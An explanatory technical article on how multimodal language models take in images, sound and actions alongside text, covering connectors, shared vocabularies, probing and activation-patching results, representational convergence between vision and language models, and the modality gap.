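# How multimodal models represent images, sound and actions alongside text

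## How images, sound and actions enter a language model

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes in images, sound or other signals alongside text and usually answers in text. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare more than forty such models, some of which also produce pictures, speech or video. They leave out models whose architecture they could not verify. The makers of the strongest commercial systems publish little about internal design, so most public knowledge of the inner workings of multimodal models comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

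Engineers can write down every arithmetic step a model takes to get from a picture to an answer, but they cannot tell from the arithmetic alone what the intermediate numbers represent. The model might turn the picture into something like words, keep it in a form of its own, or do some of each.

### The machinery of a text model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of the first version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 131,072 entries; *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes that model's successor. The embedding matrix is a table with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and the model begins by looking up the row for every token in its input.

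The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer does two things to the vector h at a given position. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at each position. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a second table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every item in the vocabulary. The scores at the last position determine the next token, which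 the model appends to the sequence before repeating the process.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes a typical prompt as general instructions, followed by the image and then the user's question. Under strict causal attention, the vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks.

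Placing a task description before an image changes the vectors that represent the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a given property from internal vectors. The probes had to tell from an object's image vectors alone whether the task referred to that object. They did little better than chance in the early layers and were most accurate in the middle to late ones. When the preceding text was empty or only described objects, they stayed at chance in every layer.

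### One photograph and one question

Suppose a user supplies a photograph of an ostrich, 336 pixels square, and asks, "What animal is this?" An adapter-based model, which joins a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model, first passes the photograph through the vision network, called the encoder. One common encoder, CLIP, learned by matching pictures to their captions. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides a photograph of this size into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and returns one vector for each of the 576 patches. Attention in this type of encoder usually connects every patch to every other, so the vector for a patch of neck can carry information about the whole bird.

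The encoder's vectors have the wrong length and the wrong coordinates for the language model. A connector, the small trained module between the two networks, maps each of them into the space where the word embeddings lie. If v₁ to vₘ are the encoder's outputs and e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the question's tokens, then the language model receives

x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

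and proj is the connector. Here m is 576 and n is a handful. From this point on the computation is the ordinary one for text: the same layers process the patches and the words. At the positions of the question, attention can bring in content from the 576 image positions, and at the last position the unembedding matrix should give "ostrich", or its first piece, the highest score.

Krojer and colleagues trained nothing but the connector in their own models and left the encoder and the language model as they were; that so small a module suffices needs an explanation of its own. Their training signal was the usual one:

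loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image)

The sum includes only the caption's tokens, so it leaves out the model's predictions at image positions. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other embodied systems, calls this common practice.

Because of this restriction, training shapes the image vectors only through their effect on words that come later in the sequence, and any vector that helps predict those words will do. One can multiply the vector for a patch of feathers by the unembedding matrix and see which words score highest, and methods called vocabulary lenses do this or something close to it. But the model was not trained to make "feather" score highest there. Some researchers regard the lack of such a target as a defect. The method in *DV-SFT* (2026) adds one for images that contain writing, by training the model to name, at each image position, the word visible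 in that patch. Where no one has added such a target, recognisable words at image positions are a discovery about the model, because training did not require it to produce them.

### Connectors, codes and separate output modules

In the connector design, the language model receives continuous vectors, which can take any value. Sound can enter the same way. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smaller models in Google's Gemma 4 family use an audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond slices, and the language model takes in the resulting vectors directly. The maximum number of vectors that the family's image encoders produce per picture ranges from 70 to 1,120, depending on the setting.

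One member of the family, Gemma 4 12B, has no encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and uses a single linear projection to turn each patch's raw colour values into a vector of 3,840 numbers, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested how accurately probes could recover visual cues at different layers. For this model, accuracy was only 14 to 30 per cent at the input vectors and peaked around the ninth layer of the language model. In models with an encoder, it peaked late in the encoder or early in the language model. The first layers of an encoder-free model therefore seem to do much of what a vision encoder does in other models, so "the language model's early layers" refers to different stages of image processing in the two kinds of model.

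A second design turns the picture into discrete codes and adds them to the vocabulary. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, set the two side by side in a notation that, slightly adapted, reads:

connector: output = LLM([proj(encoder(image)); Emb(text)])

shared vocabulary: output = LLM([Emb(codes(image)); Emb(text)])

In the second line, a single embedding matrix, Emb, supplies the vectors for both image codes and words, as in Apertus 1.5. Its developers extended the 131,072 text entries with 131,072 image codes, 4,096 audio codes and 200 reserved slots for markers and similar uses. Each image code covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens. A minute of sound becomes 2,400. Xu and colleagues write that, to the model, a picture coded this way is "a text document in a language it has not seen before". The comparison also fits because the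 image codes come from a network that learned only to reconstruct pixels, so a code starts out with no connection to any caption or concept.

Discrete codes allow a model to be trained to predict the next image code just as it predicts the next word. Apertus 1.5 was trained this way only in its first stage. From the second stage on, its training targets were only text, and the released model can output only text. Even when the targets at image positions are image codes, training again does not push the vectors at those positions to correspond to words.

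Whether a model uses a connector or codes does not reliably show whether it was adapted from a language model or is natively multimodal, meaning trained on mixed sequences from the start. Apertus 1.5 uses codes but was built from a finished text model, while Gemma 4 12B takes continuous vectors and was trained from scratch. Papers also use the word "native" differently. An and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5-VL, which has a separate vision encoder. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for models that learned images and text together from scratch, without a pretrained language model, and can generate both. Results about "native" models in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

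Speech and movement also pose a problem at the output, because a text model's unembedding matrix yields only words. One solution is to add sound codes, or action tokens that stand for units of movement, to the vocabulary the model predicts. The other is to use a separate output module. An and colleagues describe a Thinker–Talker arrangement, in which a large model reasons and a small one produces speech. Some vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output robot movements, similarly pass internal vectors to a module that computes motor commands. Information can then travel from the camera to the motors without being put into words.

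### Three possible answers

A model could represent the patch of ostrich neck in several ways. The connector or the first few layers may turn it into roughly the vector that the word "neck" would have in a suitable sentence, so that the rest of the model processes it like part of a written description. The patch may instead stay in a separate region of the vector space, with directions that text never uses, and later word positions may extract relevant information from there. Or the model may represent some content, such as the kind of animal, in a form shared by pictures and words, and other content, such as exact position or texture, in a form specific to images. The representation could also change with depth or differ between designs.

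Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from conflating three findings, none of which implies the others. A study may show that image vectors lie close to text vectors, that researchers can read the content of image vectors out as words, or that the model uses that content to produce its answer.

### Closeness, readability and use

Closeness between vectors is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Li and colleagues argue mathematically that a shared vocabulary keeps the distance between modalities near zero at every layer, but they tested the claim on DNA sequences and text. Serra and colleagues measured image and text vectors in Chameleon, a natively multimodal model with a shared vocabulary, and found them almost at right angles throughout, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10.

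Chameleon relies on the content of images even though its representations of images and text are far apart. Serra and colleagues gave it photographs of animals followed by the words "This animal is a", and found that much of the attention from the text positions went to the marker that closes the image. Blocking attention to that single marker sharply lowered performance on classification, question answering and captioning.

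Readability asks whether an observer can recover the content. Vocabulary lenses look for words directly. A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, and in its linear form it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

from an internal vector h, with W and b learned from labelled examples and g turning the result into a prediction. A probe that detects "three legs" has therefore not found the word "three" in the vector; the researcher supplied the label. A powerful enough probe may also succeed by exploiting accidents of the data, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its accuracy with that of the same probe trained on random labels. A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is present. Later layers may ignore it.

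Closeness can even fall as readability rises. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compares several variants of one model on a visual question-answering benchmark. Variants with higher benchmark accuracy tended to have higher probe accuracy on certain hidden states (a correlation of 0.98) but lower cosine alignment of those same states (−0.94).

To find out about use, one has to intervene. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its internal vectors with those from another run, and lets the computation continue. If M is a measure of the output, such as the difference in score between two answers, the effect of the replaced vectors is

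effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

A clear effect shows that the vectors can change the answer. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because the model may carry the same information by another route.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) applied both methods to altered pictures in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with a third leg edited in, with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" Across 197 such pairs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. The correct count could often still be recovered from the model's middle layers. In 49.8 per cent of cases where the model gave the familiar number instead, a reliable probe at some middle layer put more than half its probability on the true count.

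Zhou and colleagues then ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced its vector with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. Replacing it in the middle layers barely changed the answer. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 (in units of the model's output scores), but it reached only 0.301 at the last layer. A swap at the last layer transfers the edited picture's whole effect on the answer, so the third leg made very little difference to this model's answer, even though a probe could detect it.

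Their probes and patches apply only to the last position of the prompt, where the model has already gathered information from the image, so they don't show what the image positions themselves represent. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) examines those positions for diagrams. In models such as LLaVA 1.5, linear probes could recover the diagram's content from vectors at the image positions inside the language model, including content the model got wrong in its answers.

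## Why a small connector can join a vision model to a language model

The text that trains a language model mentions ostriches many times, but nothing in that training involves 576 vectors computed from a photograph. Engineers can nevertheless freeze the language model, which means leaving all its weights unchanged, train a connector on captioned pictures, and end up with a system that describes images. The connector can be as simple as one matrix W and one vector b:

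p = Wv + b

This linear map can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift the encoder's vector space but cannot bend it. If no flat boundary separates the encoder's vectors for ostriches from those for emus, none will separate them after the map is applied. It must therefore be mostly the encoder or the language model that sorts a picture's content into usable categories.

### Early demonstrations

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built a system called Frozen around a 7-billion-parameter language model. They kept the language model fixed and trained a vision network from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing the error signal back through the language model. The vision network turned each image into just two vectors, which the language model received before the caption, like two extra words.

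The team then tested Frozen on answering questions about pictures, which it had not been trained to do. It answered 29.5 per cent correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and 38.2 per cent with four. Much of this was guesswork, since a version trained on blacked-out images reached 26.2 and 33.3 per cent. When the team let the language model's weights change as well, the scores fell to 24.0 and 29.2 per cent. The team attributed this drop to captions being much scarcer than other text.

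Frozen could also use facts that could only have come from the text model. Its training captions had general words such as "person" in place of proper names, yet in one hand-picked example the system, shown an aeroplane, named the Wright brothers as its inventors. On questions that need outside knowledge, its accuracy with four examples was 12.6 per cent, against 6.6 per cent with a smaller text model of 400 million parameters.

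Frozen's vision network was trained from the start to produce whatever the text model could use, so none of this shows that vision models and language models resemble each other. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) instead used an already trained vision encoder and kept it from adapting to the language model, GPT-J. They froze both and trained only a linear map between them. For CLIP, the map is a matrix with 3,072 × 4,096 entries, or about 12.6 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the number of parameters in GPT-J.

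The three encoders differed in how much language their training included. CLIP learned from full captions, NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort photographs into named categories, and BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, with no labels or captions.

| Encoder | Caption score (CIDEr-D, COCO) | Animal photographs with the right animal named | Questions answered correctly, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
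| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

The language model answered questions worse with BEIT's vectors than with no picture. But when a caption based on those vectors named the wrong animal, that animal was on average as close to the right one in a standard taxonomy as CLIP's wrong guesses were. BEIT's vectors seem to have conveyed roughly what kind of animal was in the picture, but not which one.

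Probes applied directly to BEIT also recovered fine categories less well than probes on the other two encoders, so the linear map was not the only cause. Additional training on image classification raised BEIT's caption score from 22.3 to 51.0. This is the study's cleanest comparison because it keeps the architecture fixed, whereas the number of vectors per image ranged from 2 to 196 across the three encoders.

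### Three candidate explanations

Vision models and language models may develop similar internal structure because their data come from the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. If so, a connector only has to align two similar sets of representations.

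A language model may also learn a good deal about how things look from text alone. Huh and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who had language models write code that draws pictures. A vision model trained only on those pictures learned decent visual representations.

Or the connector itself may translate, having learned from millions of captions which vectors make the language model produce which words. These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. Convergence should be measurable before anyone trains a connector, whereas a connector that translates should output vectors that already resemble the vectors for words.

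### Measuring convergence

Huh and colleagues ran pictures through vision models and the matching captions through language models, then asked whether the two kinds of model agree about which items are similar. Their measure is mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. For each pair i, one finds the k pictures nearest to picture i in the vision model and the k captions nearest to caption i in the language model, and computes the fraction that match:

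sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The agreement is the mean of sᵢ over all pairs. It depends only on which items are near each other, so the two models can use different coordinates and vectors of different lengths.

Suppose we have six captioned photographs, of an ostrich, an emu, a penguin, a giraffe, a bus and a lorry, and we compare the two nearest neighbours of each (k = 2). The vision model might place the ostrich nearest to the emu and the giraffe, which also have long necks, while the language model places the ostrich's caption nearest to those of the emu and the penguin, which also cannot fly. The models share one of the two neighbours, the emu, so the ostrich scores 0.5. If the six photographs score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the agreement is their average, 0.67. Unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), where n is the number of photographs with captions. That is 0.4 here, and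 about 0.01 for 1,024 photographs with k = 10.

The original evidence came from captioned Wikipedia images. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more it agrees with vision models. The agreement was still modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) put it at 0.135 for one typical pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

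### Larger collections and finer distinctions

Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Longer vectors inflate certain measures, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing each score many times with the captions shuffled and counting only the amount by which the original score exceeded the shuffled ones.

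After this correction, the correlation between language ability and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is fine-grained. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest to an ostrich may include any large bird. With many more ostriches in the collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be ostriches in the same pose, while the language model's are captions that mention the same zoo. Both sets are reasonable, but if they don't overlap, the score is zero. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs and kept k at 10, agreement between vision and language models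 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when k was kept at 1 per cent of the collection.

Sparse captions explain part of the gap between vision models and language models. On ImageNet photographs with generated descriptions of up to 500 words, longer descriptions increased the agreement between them, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that plateau, on a measure that ranks all pairwise distances, agreement was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement among vision models.

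One of several replies, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), points out that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so at least part of the collapse comes from a harder test. The paper also shows that the shuffling correction can erase a real trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs. In one model family, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, while the trend at fixed layers kept its sign. Convergence in overall geometry therefore remains an open question. The paper's first point does not restore the case for fine-grained agreement, however, because two models that organised everything alike would pass the harder test too, and pairs of the same modality came much closer to passing it.

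Koepke and colleagues also report that newer language models' agreement with vision models no longer rises with their scores on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge benchmark was 0.26 with one set of short captions but 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise finds that correcting for noise in captions changes which models rank highest. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they found the trend again only at the coarse scale.

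Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that they converge on relations between items rather than exact distances. Its evidence includes trees that connect all the items in a collection by the shortest links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the tree links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the neighbour test. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three modalities and argues that the other two move towards language.

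Vision and language models agree coarsely, at about the level of detail that BEIT passed on to GPT-J. This coarse agreement may help to explain why the map between them can be so simple. Herbst and colleagues captured most of the agreement in roughly 100 dimensions, while the language models use 1,536 to 5,120. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the directions which push vision and language models towards particular words mostly match after a rotation, which is a linear map.

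Convergence does not fully explain why a small connector works. Two models can agree on every item's nearest neighbours while their distances differ in ways that no linear map can undo. The tests also compare one vector for a whole picture with one for a whole caption, whereas a connector passes on separate patches. Agreement is strongest in later layers, and in one pair it peaked at layer 30 of the language model, but a connector feeds the patches into the first layer.

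### What leaves the connector

If the connector translated pictures into words, its output should lie near the embeddings of the right words. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a tool called EmbedLens to check this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. EmbedLens lists the vocabulary items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to an image vector. It can be used on the connector's output before any layer of the language model has changed it.

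In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied model that uses CLIP, they found three groups of image vectors:

- Sink tokens are almost identical whatever the picture shows. Some stand out in CLIP by their unusual length, and others attract heavy attention inside the language model. Their nearest vocabulary items are fragments such as "igh" and "jav".
- Dead tokens, about 30 per cent of the total, also barely vary between pictures. They lie far from the text embeddings and receive little attention.
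- Alive tokens, about 60 per cent, lie closer to the text embeddings and change with the picture. Of the 576 vectors for the ostrich photograph, about 345 would be alive.

Deleting vectors directly tests whether the model uses them. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 52.7 across the team's benchmarks. It scored 52.8 without the sink tokens and 53.7 without the dead tokens. Randomly deleting the same number of other vectors as there were dead tokens lowered the score to 50.1.

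This grouping does not occur in every multimodal model. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, they traced the dead tokens to the last layers of CLIP, so a different encoder may not produce dead tokens.

To test how much one alive token can hold, the researchers shrank objects and short strings of text until each fitted inside a single patch, then asked LLaVA-1.5 about them. The model recognised only six of the objects, but for five of those it also gave the right colour and number. It could read "Jack" but often failed on strings that its vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "gb". When an object and its background differed in colour, it tended to report the background colour. The test used only 70 images, and CLIP's attention may have spread some of the information to neighbouring patches.

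In one sense, objects, colours and writing must be encoded before the language model starts, since it has no other access to the picture. It is harder to establish how much further processing the vectors need. Judged by their nearest words, most need much more. Among vectors for patches that fell on a labelled object, only about 2 per cent had the object's name among their nearest words when they entered the language model, rising to about 10 per cent after the seventh layer.

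### Skipping the early layers

A vector can be useful without resembling a word, so Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with parts of its image processing switched off. They disabled the attention updates at image positions in one version and the MLP updates there in another. In both, text positions could still use the image vectors. Scores for general questions barely changed. The score for locating a described object fell from 54.0 to 50.6 in one version and to 37.2 in the other, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version got which score.

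They then passed only text through the early layers and introduced the connector's image vectors at a chosen later layer. They trained a separate model for each choice of layer.

| Layer where image vectors enter | Average score | Locating described objects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 5 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| 6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

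Fan and colleagues call this injection into the middle layers, and argue that the connector's output is better suited to those layers than to the first. But the language model has 32 layers, and the best entry points are rather early to count as the middle. Retraining also let each connector adapt to its own entry point. The experiment does show that image vectors can skip the first few layers, and that those layers may even do some harm when the task is to locate things.

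Image vectors pass through the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 almost unchanged, possibly because they enter the model much longer than word embeddings. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and an update that could sharply turn a short vector hardly changes the direction of a long one. When the image vectors were shrunk to a hundredth of their length, the early layers altered them much as they alter text, and the model understood pictures less well.

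Feeding the connector's output into a later layer did not make it more word-like. Nearly the same small share of vectors had the right object name among their nearest words on entry, whether they entered at the input or at layer 10. In the late-entry models, that share then rose over a longer stretch of layers, so most of the matching between patches and object names still took place inside the language model.

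## Whether image and text vectors occupy separate regions

CLIP, the encoder in many adapter-based models, is a pair of networks trained together, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, and training makes a picture's vector more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Even so, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors all lie in one region of the space and its text vectors in another, so a photograph of an ostrich does not end up beside the caption "an ostrich". They called this the modality gap, and also found it in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

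### The gap in CLIP-style encoders

Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the average image vector x and the average text vector y:

gap = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

For CLIP, on 5,000 captioned photographs, this difference has a length of 0.82. The largest possible value is 2.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text vectors partly to each network's outputs crowding into a narrow cone of directions. If vectors point evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between pairs averages zero. In three trained networks, the average was between 0.47 and 0.56. The crowding is present before training. In an image network with random weights, the average was 0.99, and random noise as input also produced a cone. Liang and colleagues traced the effect to the nonlinear steps between layers. Each random choice of starting weights gives a different cone,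 so the vectors from two separately initialised encoders start out in different regions.

Training could still bring them together, and the reason it does not lies in the contrastive loss. For image i in a batch of captioned pictures, the loss is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

with a matching term for each caption. The temperature τ sets how heavily small differences in similarity count, and in CLIP it ends up at 0.01. Adding the same constant to all of an image's similarities changes nothing, because the constant cancels. The loss can therefore be almost zero while every caption is far from every image, so long as the right caption is the least far. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's two sets of vectors towards each other, the loss went up at this low temperature.

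### What causes the gap

In a later experiment, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed three suspected causes of the gap, namely different modalities, a gap before training and mismatched pairs. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs and shifted the outputs so that they overlapped at the start. After training, a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' outputs apart every time, although their averages were only 0.06 apart.

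Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with identical starting weights on handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01 the averages ended up 0.75 apart and a classifier could separate the outputs perfectly. Above about 0.09 the averages nearly coincided and the classifier did no better than chance. At low temperatures, they argue, the loss for a pair that the model ranks wrongly is roughly

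lossᵢ ≈ (highest similarity to any item − similarity to the right item) / τ

If some wrong rankings are unavoidable, training can still lower this loss by making all the similarities closer in value. One way to do this is to cluster the text vectors tightly, away from the image vectors.

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap between image and text vectors mainly to captions that omit much of what the images show. A photograph of an ostrich also shows the grass, the light and the fence, and the image encoder cannot determine which of these the caption includes. A perfect match is therefore impossible, and training reduces the loss by pushing non-matching pairs apart instead. To test this, they made pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, and changed how many of these the captions included. The gap shrank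 as the captions included more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed even a gap that had been large at the start. On real photographs, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mager and colleagues rotated, cropped and added noise to the digits separately for each encoder, so each view had details that the other lacked, much like a photograph and a sparse caption. Fahim and colleagues used identical pairs, but their gap was tiny when measured as the difference between averages. A low temperature combined with pairs that cannot match perfectly would explain most of the evidence.

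A gap can form without separate starting cones, but they may well contribute in practice. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, analysed two tight clusters that start far apart, as CLIP's do. Early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. After that, if each item's attractions and repulsions balance, training aligns the clusters in every other direction but leaves the distance along that line unchanged.

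Such a gap does not have to affect how well the model works. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a high temperature, the gap vanished, but the share of images for which the right caption ranked first fell from 75.8 to 49.7 per cent. When they kept the temperature low and included some items of the same modality among the wrong answers, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12 and that share stayed at 75.8 per cent.

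### Separate cones inside a language model

A connector takes patch vectors from CLIP's image network but does not use its text network, so the gap in CLIP need not appear in the language model. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, looked for a gap inside language models. They joined image, video and audio encoders to frozen language models and trained only the connectors. In their main experiments, the encoders had never been trained with text.

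Shukor and Cord found that text, image, video and audio tokens each occupied a narrow cone, meaning that vectors within a modality pointed in similar directions. Text vectors were much less similar to those of the other modalities at every layer. Each dataset had its own connector, so the separation between images, video and sound may partly reflect the different encoders and connectors. But image and text tokens also stayed apart in a version of LLaVA-1.5 that used one connector for several tasks.

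The non-text vectors were longer than the text vectors, at least in the early layers, and changed less from layer to layer, much as Fan and colleagues observed in LLaVA-1.5. Both kinds of vector nonetheless relied on much the same weights, so occupying separate regions does not imply that they use separate weights. For each dataset, Shukor and Cord identified the most important weights from their size and the strength of the signals reaching them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.69 between the weights for two sets of questions about images, and 0.67 between those for one of these sets and a set of sound captions.

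The modalities also became more alike in deeper layers when Shukor and Cord compared each image's tokens with the most similar tokens in its caption. The similarity was highest in the output of the attention step, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The updates that attention makes to image and text vectors are therefore more alike than the vectors themselves.

More recent studies disagree about how far the regions merge. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that image vectors gradually merge with the text vectors when they enter as ordinary input tokens, but stay separate throughout in two designs that inject image information at successive layers. The paper compared the vectors in a three-dimensional projection, which can make two sets seem to overlap even when they differ in directions the projection leaves out.

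*Through the LENS* (2026) divides the space into many small regions and calls a region mixed if neither modality supplies 80 per cent of its vectors. In LLaVA, the share of mixed regions rose from zero at layer 8 to 5.7 per cent at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, it was 5.7 per cent at layer 9, 0.7 per cent at layer 18 and 1.5 per cent at layer 27. More than nine in ten regions therefore belonged mainly to one modality at every layer measured. The mixed regions the study examined contained patches and words for related concepts.

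When the vectors change also depends on the model's design. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) reports that text vectors adapt first in adapter-based models and image vectors only later, but that image vectors change from earlier layers in the models it classes as native.

### The narrow gate in Chameleon

Serra and colleagues compared two models trained from scratch on images and text, Chameleon and Emu3, with four built on pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. They used 10,000 captioned photographs. In Chameleon, image and text vectors were nearly at right angles in every layer. The median cosine similarity between them started at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA, but it fell to zero by the last layers in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA.

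Serra and colleagues also sorted the vectors into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the modalities. In Chameleon and Emu3 the score was always 1, so no cluster contained both images and text. In LLaVA it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6, and the other three adapted models behaved similarly.

If the modalities stay this far apart, information must cross between them somewhere. Serra and colleagues looked for positions that receive a lot of attention from the text and also contain information about what the picture shows. To measure how much of this information a position contains, they took the 30 nearest neighbours of its vector across many animal photographs and counted how many came from photographs of the same kind of animal.

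In Chameleon, the image token that received the most attention from text held little information about which animal the image showed. In the middle and final layers, the last image token received between 66 and 86 per cent of the attention from text to the image, but its neighbouring vectors almost never came from images of the same animal. For the end-of-image marker, the share of matching neighbours rose above 0.4. In LLaVA, this information was in the ordinary image positions, with little in the marker.

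To find out which positions the models use, the researchers stopped text positions from attending either to the marker or to all the image positions before it.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions (COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
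| Emu3, captions (COCO) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions (COCO) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking the marker did more damage to Chameleon than blocking all the image positions, because when only the image positions were blocked, the marker could still collect information from the image and pass it on. Serra and colleagues call the marker a "narrow gate". The description suits Emu3 less well, because blocking the image positions hurt that model's question answering more than blocking the marker did.

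The researchers also used activation patching to replace the marker's vector with one from a picture of a different animal. At the layers where this worked best, the new animal became more probable than the original in about 90 per cent of cases in Chameleon and 75 per cent in Emu3. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

With more training, a model can learn to pass image information to the text by other routes. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the marker hidden from the text, its performance without the marker recovered almost to the normal level.

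Serra and colleagues suggest that separation and the gate result from a combination of training from scratch, learning to generate images, and using image codes that describe local detail instead of concepts. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three features, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. Learning to generate images is not enough to keep the modalities separate, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images but mix the modalities in late layers. Training from scratch does not seem to guarantee complete separation either. *Gestalt* (2026) compared models at layer 24 and found partial overlap in a version of Qwen3.8 pretrained from scratch on mixed data, though many text vectors remained separate.

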